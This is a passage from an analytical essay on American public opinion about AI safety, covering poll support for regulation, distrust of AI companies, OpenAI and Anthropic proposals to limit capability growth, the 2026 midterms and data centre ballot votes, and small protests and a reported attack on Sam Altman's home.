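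There is firmer evidence that support for regulation varies with which institution people trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), based on an American survey from 2023, found that support was lower among people who trusted companies to develop AI safely and higher among people who trusted the government to regulate it. These are associations, but they suggest that a safety campaign could reduce support for regulation if it restored trust in AI companies.

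### The companies' latest proposals

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman wrote with OpenAI, presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to restrict it. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures became more reliable and people's abilities grew. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested defining the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

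The same day, Amodei published an essay calling for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and better protect its model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

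Anthropic replied to OpenAI's proposal on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In it, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected to using perplexity as the measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards other training methods.

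Landymore responded sarcastically to Altman's concern about the speed of AI: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." Landymore has a point, because Altman runs one of the few companies that could slow down. A delay is more convincing than an essay because it costs money and gives competitors time to catch up. But outsiders cannot easily check whether the model would have been ready in November anyway. Most people also cannot tell whether Kaplan's objections to perplexity are purely technical or also serve Anthropic's interests. They would have to rely on someone who understands the measure and works for neither company.

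Nobody seems to have measured public trust in these proposals yet. Quinnipiac asked about AI company leaders two months before OpenAI and Anthropic made the proposals. Its result may not predict trust in the proposals, because people who distrust Altman may still welcome a limit on what his company can build.

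## Support for safety measures and willingness to act

Americans back almost every AI safety measure that pollsters ask about, usually by large majorities. Yet in one poll after the November 2026 midterms, only 1% of voters said AI had driven their vote. Distrust of AI companies may explain some of the support, and distrust of government may explain some of the inaction, but researchers have done little to test either explanation directly.

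### Which measures people support

These results come from three polls in September 2026 by Quinnipiac, Reuters/Ipsos (in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*) and AP-NORC (in Ortutay and Sanders).

| Pollster | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | How important is it that the United States establish guardrails for AI systems? | 91% important (74% very, 17% somewhat), 7% not |
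| Quinnipiac | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac | What should US companies do about the pace of development? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Which matters more, safe and responsible development or a lead over other countries? | 73% safety, 23% lead |
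| AP-NORC | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |

*Questions shortened.*

The 91% is the least informative of these figures because "guardrails" could mean anything from age limits on chatbots to a licence for every large model, and few people would call them unimportant.

The question about independent standards is better because it describes a legal requirement and mentions a drawback, slower development. But this is a drawback only to people who want AI to develop quickly, and in the AP-NORC poll 64% thought it was already developing too fast. Many of the 86% may have seen the slowdown as a second benefit.

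More people would mind losing ground to other countries, but most still chose safety when Reuters and Ipsos mentioned this drawback. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a similar result from a Fox News poll, in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Neither question specified how far behind the United States might fall.

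In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% of respondents chose stopping or slowing AI development, and the other 23% picked one of two other options or gave no opinion. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's "stop" option meant that companies should stop until their systems' safety can be evaluated, so respondents who chose it might have had in mind anything from a few weeks of testing to a halt lasting decades.

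Other surveys have found more support for stopping. In Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, just under two-thirds backed a pause. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These results don't necessarily conflict with Quinnipiac's 30%. "Pause" sounds more temporary than "stop", and a person can want today's AI models to improve more slowly and also want nobody to build a superintelligence.

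When pollsters offer mandatory safety rules as an alternative to a ban, people tend to prefer the rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in a June poll, voters preferred required safeguards to either a ban or no regulation. The least popular proposal was to override state AI laws. The institute is an advocacy group with an interest in the result, but Quinnipiac, which has no such interest, found much the same preference.

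### Where the parties differ

Partisan differences are small on some questions but not on others, although the AI Policy Institute calls them negligible. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. But similar shares of both parties gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm, and Republicans about economic growth and competition with countries like China.

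In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. A bill presented as keeping humans in control of AI might attract more Republican voters than one presented as slowing AI down, even if both required the same tests.

### How distrust can work in two directions

Distrust of AI executives could raise support for binding outside rules while lowering support for safety work that companies run themselves. Someone who thinks executives will cut corners has good reason to want outside inspectors with legal powers and to dismiss an executive's promise to inspect the company's own models.

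Distrust of experts could have a similar effect. A person who thinks AI scientists are careless might support strict safety standards until they learn that a panel of AI scientists would write them. Quinnipiac's question described the standards as independent but did not say who would set them, and Balara reports little agreement among voters on who should regulate AI. In the Annenberg survey, only 52% wanted the federal government rather than the states to lead. Some of the 86% would probably oppose whichever body was chosen.

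People might also turn against outside regulation if they expect AI companies to weaken it. In a Newsweek discussion reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, summed up the industry's message to politicians as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really". A voter who agrees with Penniman might see a new AI safety agency as only for show.

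Only part of this has been tested, and only with surveys. The best evidence for the first direction is the 2023 American survey, in which people who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less likely to support regulation, but this association does not establish cause. The Annenberg figures are consistent with it, though they concern pessimism rather than trust. Among people who expected AI's impact to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive.

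The second direction is mostly conjecture. Most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had limited confidence that AI companies could regulate themselves, and 73% said the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Bryson Gillette's respondents preferred to have scientific bodies and regulators make decisions rather than companies. But these answers are little more than expressions of distrust. They do not show whether people who distrust Anthropic would oppose a particular measure, such as Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside the company. Some might welcome it as better than nothing.

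To test the theory, researchers could tell a random half of their respondents that Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks, then ask all respondents how much they support legally required audits and voluntary testing by companies. If the theory is right, the news would raise support for audits and lower support for voluntary testing.

### Do distrust and support for standards go together?

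In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in AI company leaders and 86% supported independent standards. At least 60% must therefore have held both views, because the 26% who did not express distrust and the 14% who did not support the standards together made up at most 40% of respondents. The overlap could have been as high as 74% if everyone who distrusted the leaders supported the standards.

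By this calculation, most Americans hold both views. Any two views this common must overlap a great deal, so the overlap does not show that distrustful people are more likely than others to support the standards.

| People in 100 who hold both views | Support for standards among those who distrust the leaders | Support among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (the minimum) | 81% | 100% |
| 64 | 86% | 85% |
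| 74 (the maximum) | 100% | 46% |

*Three possibilities that all fit Quinnipiac's totals.*

At the minimum, people who distrust the leaders would be less supportive of standards than everyone else. At 64, they would be about as supportive as everyone else, and at the maximum they would be much more supportive. The totals alone can't show which of these is closest to the truth.

Even the maximum would not prove that distrust causes support. Fear of AI could cause both, since a frightened person may blame the people building it and want someone to restrain them. Support could also cause distrust, if people who already wanted regulation lost trust in companies that lobbied against it.

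### Why so much support can produce so little action

People can support a measure in a poll without doing anything about it. Signing a petition takes only a minute or two, but in the three-country experiment on AI and jobs, few of the people who said they would sign one did. Writing to a representative or joining a march takes longer.

AI's low salience also means that a senator who ignores the 86% may lose few votes.

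Voters who care about AI may also have no party they trust to handle it. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on the issue. Although 67% disapproved of how President Trump was dealing with AI, the Democrats had little advantage. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who wants regulation, told the AP she was frustrated with Trump but doubted that the Democrats would do better.

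Many voters doubt the federal government as well as the parties. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has hardly changed since 2023. People who expect regulation to fail have little reason to campaign for it.

Finally, people may think nothing they do will make a difference. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who feared losing his job, said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He is right in the narrow sense that one person's signature or vote almost never decides anything. Most campaigns face this problem, but it is worse for AI because people may also think no American law could stop a company in another country.

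Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said in the Newsweek discussion that voters were angry less about any specific effect of AI than about a world that seemed to be changing faster and slipping out of their control. That feeling is hard to turn into support for a particular bill. Mamo admitted that policymakers did not yet have a robust set of answers, at least on jobs.

These explanations probably all contribute, but nobody has measured how much each one matters. Pollsters could learn more by asking people who support independent standards why they have not contacted anyone about them.

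### Did AI change votes in the 2026 midterms?

AI decided few votes directly. Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said in the Newsweek discussion that AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1%. Other polls are consistent with this. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned with economics. In an AP-NORC survey before the election, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

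When Buchanan asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents still put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. If voters want a crackdown but did not base their vote on it, the winners can decide how hard to pursue it.

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, and that super PACs favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

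Both accounts could be right. If AI decided the votes of 1% of the electorate, and 80% of that group backed the candidate who is tougher on AI instead of splitting evenly, that candidate's margin would grow by only 0.6 percentage points. This would change the result only in a very close race. However, AI may also have influenced people who gave a different main reason. Someone who blamed a data centre for a higher electricity bill might have told Buchanan that the cost of living drove their vote.

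The super PACs' poor results are weak evidence of a backlash. The Democrats won control of Congress in an election mainly about the economy, and Leading the Future's affiliated groups had backed candidates from both parties, so some of their candidates would probably have lost regardless of what voters thought of AI. Individual races are no clearer. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but Abbott lost while Shapiro won.

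### The votes against data centres

Voters took a clearer stand when they voted on data centres directly. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposed review requirement for data centres and other developments.

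The results match national opinion. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own communities. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in the Newsweek discussion that Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on the issue in the places that voted for restrictions.

Most objections to data centres had little to do with extinction. People worried about electricity bills, water and the environment, and participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Persily thought that wider anxiety about AI also influenced how people saw the buildings. This is plausible, but the ballot results don't show how much of the opposition came from that anxiety and how much from a dislike of living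 near large, noisy buildings.

The votes suggest that people will act on an AI issue when they face a specific decision and expect to see the result. Residents who vote against a data centre may stop it, but they had no chance to vote on whether anyone should build a superintelligence. Still, they were already at the polling station, so marking one more box took little effort. A state ballot measure on independent safety standards would better test whether the 86% would vote the way they answer polls.

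### Petitions, protests and donations

The Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence has more than 134,000 signatures. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so if Quinnipiac's 30% is right, about 80 million want companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. Even if every signatory were American, there would be only about one signature for every 600 people who want companies to stop. Most of those people may never have heard of the petition, so the gap may partly reflect a lack of publicity rather than unwillingness to sign.

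Protests about AI safety have been small. In September 2025 a few people went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. A year later, when public concern was high, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) illustrated the AP-NORC poll with a photograph of a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

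The movement against nuclear weapons shows that majority support can go with much larger protests than those over AI. A nuclear freeze was about as popular in 1982 as independent AI standards are now, and in June of that year about a million people rallied in New York's Central Park. The freeze campaign had a single demand that fit in one sentence, and churches and local groups organised its supporters. AI campaigners want different things, from audits to a worldwide ban, and their movement is much younger. Either difference could affect the size of protests more than people's level of worry does.

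Donations are harder to compare with public opinion because the best-documented money on both sides comes from companies and rich individuals, such as the backers of Leading the Future. Researchers would need small donors' records or a survey question about giving to learn whether worried members of the public contribute much.

### Attacks on AI executives and offices

A few people have threatened or used violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside its offices after a reported threat, according to Wired. On 10 April 2026 someone firebombed Sam Altman's home in the city. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were investigating whether the accused, a man from Texas, had help. They wanted to identify a young woman who had called his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout.

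ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge had set a date for the preliminary hearing, and gave new details about the accused man's mental health. As of July, no court had decided whether he carried out the attack.

The April 2026 attack took place five months before Coxon resigned and Amodei called for slower development, so those warnings cannot have caused it. Earlier warnings, films and reports about billionaires' bunkers did precede the attack, but timing alone does not show that any of them played a part.

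The experiments with *The Hunger Games* measured only how justifiable people thought violence was, so they don't fill that gap. To connect a story or warning with this attack, investigators would need evidence of what the attacker read, believed and intended. Even a statement from him blaming AI would not fully explain the attack, because millions of people have heard the same warnings and done nothing violent.
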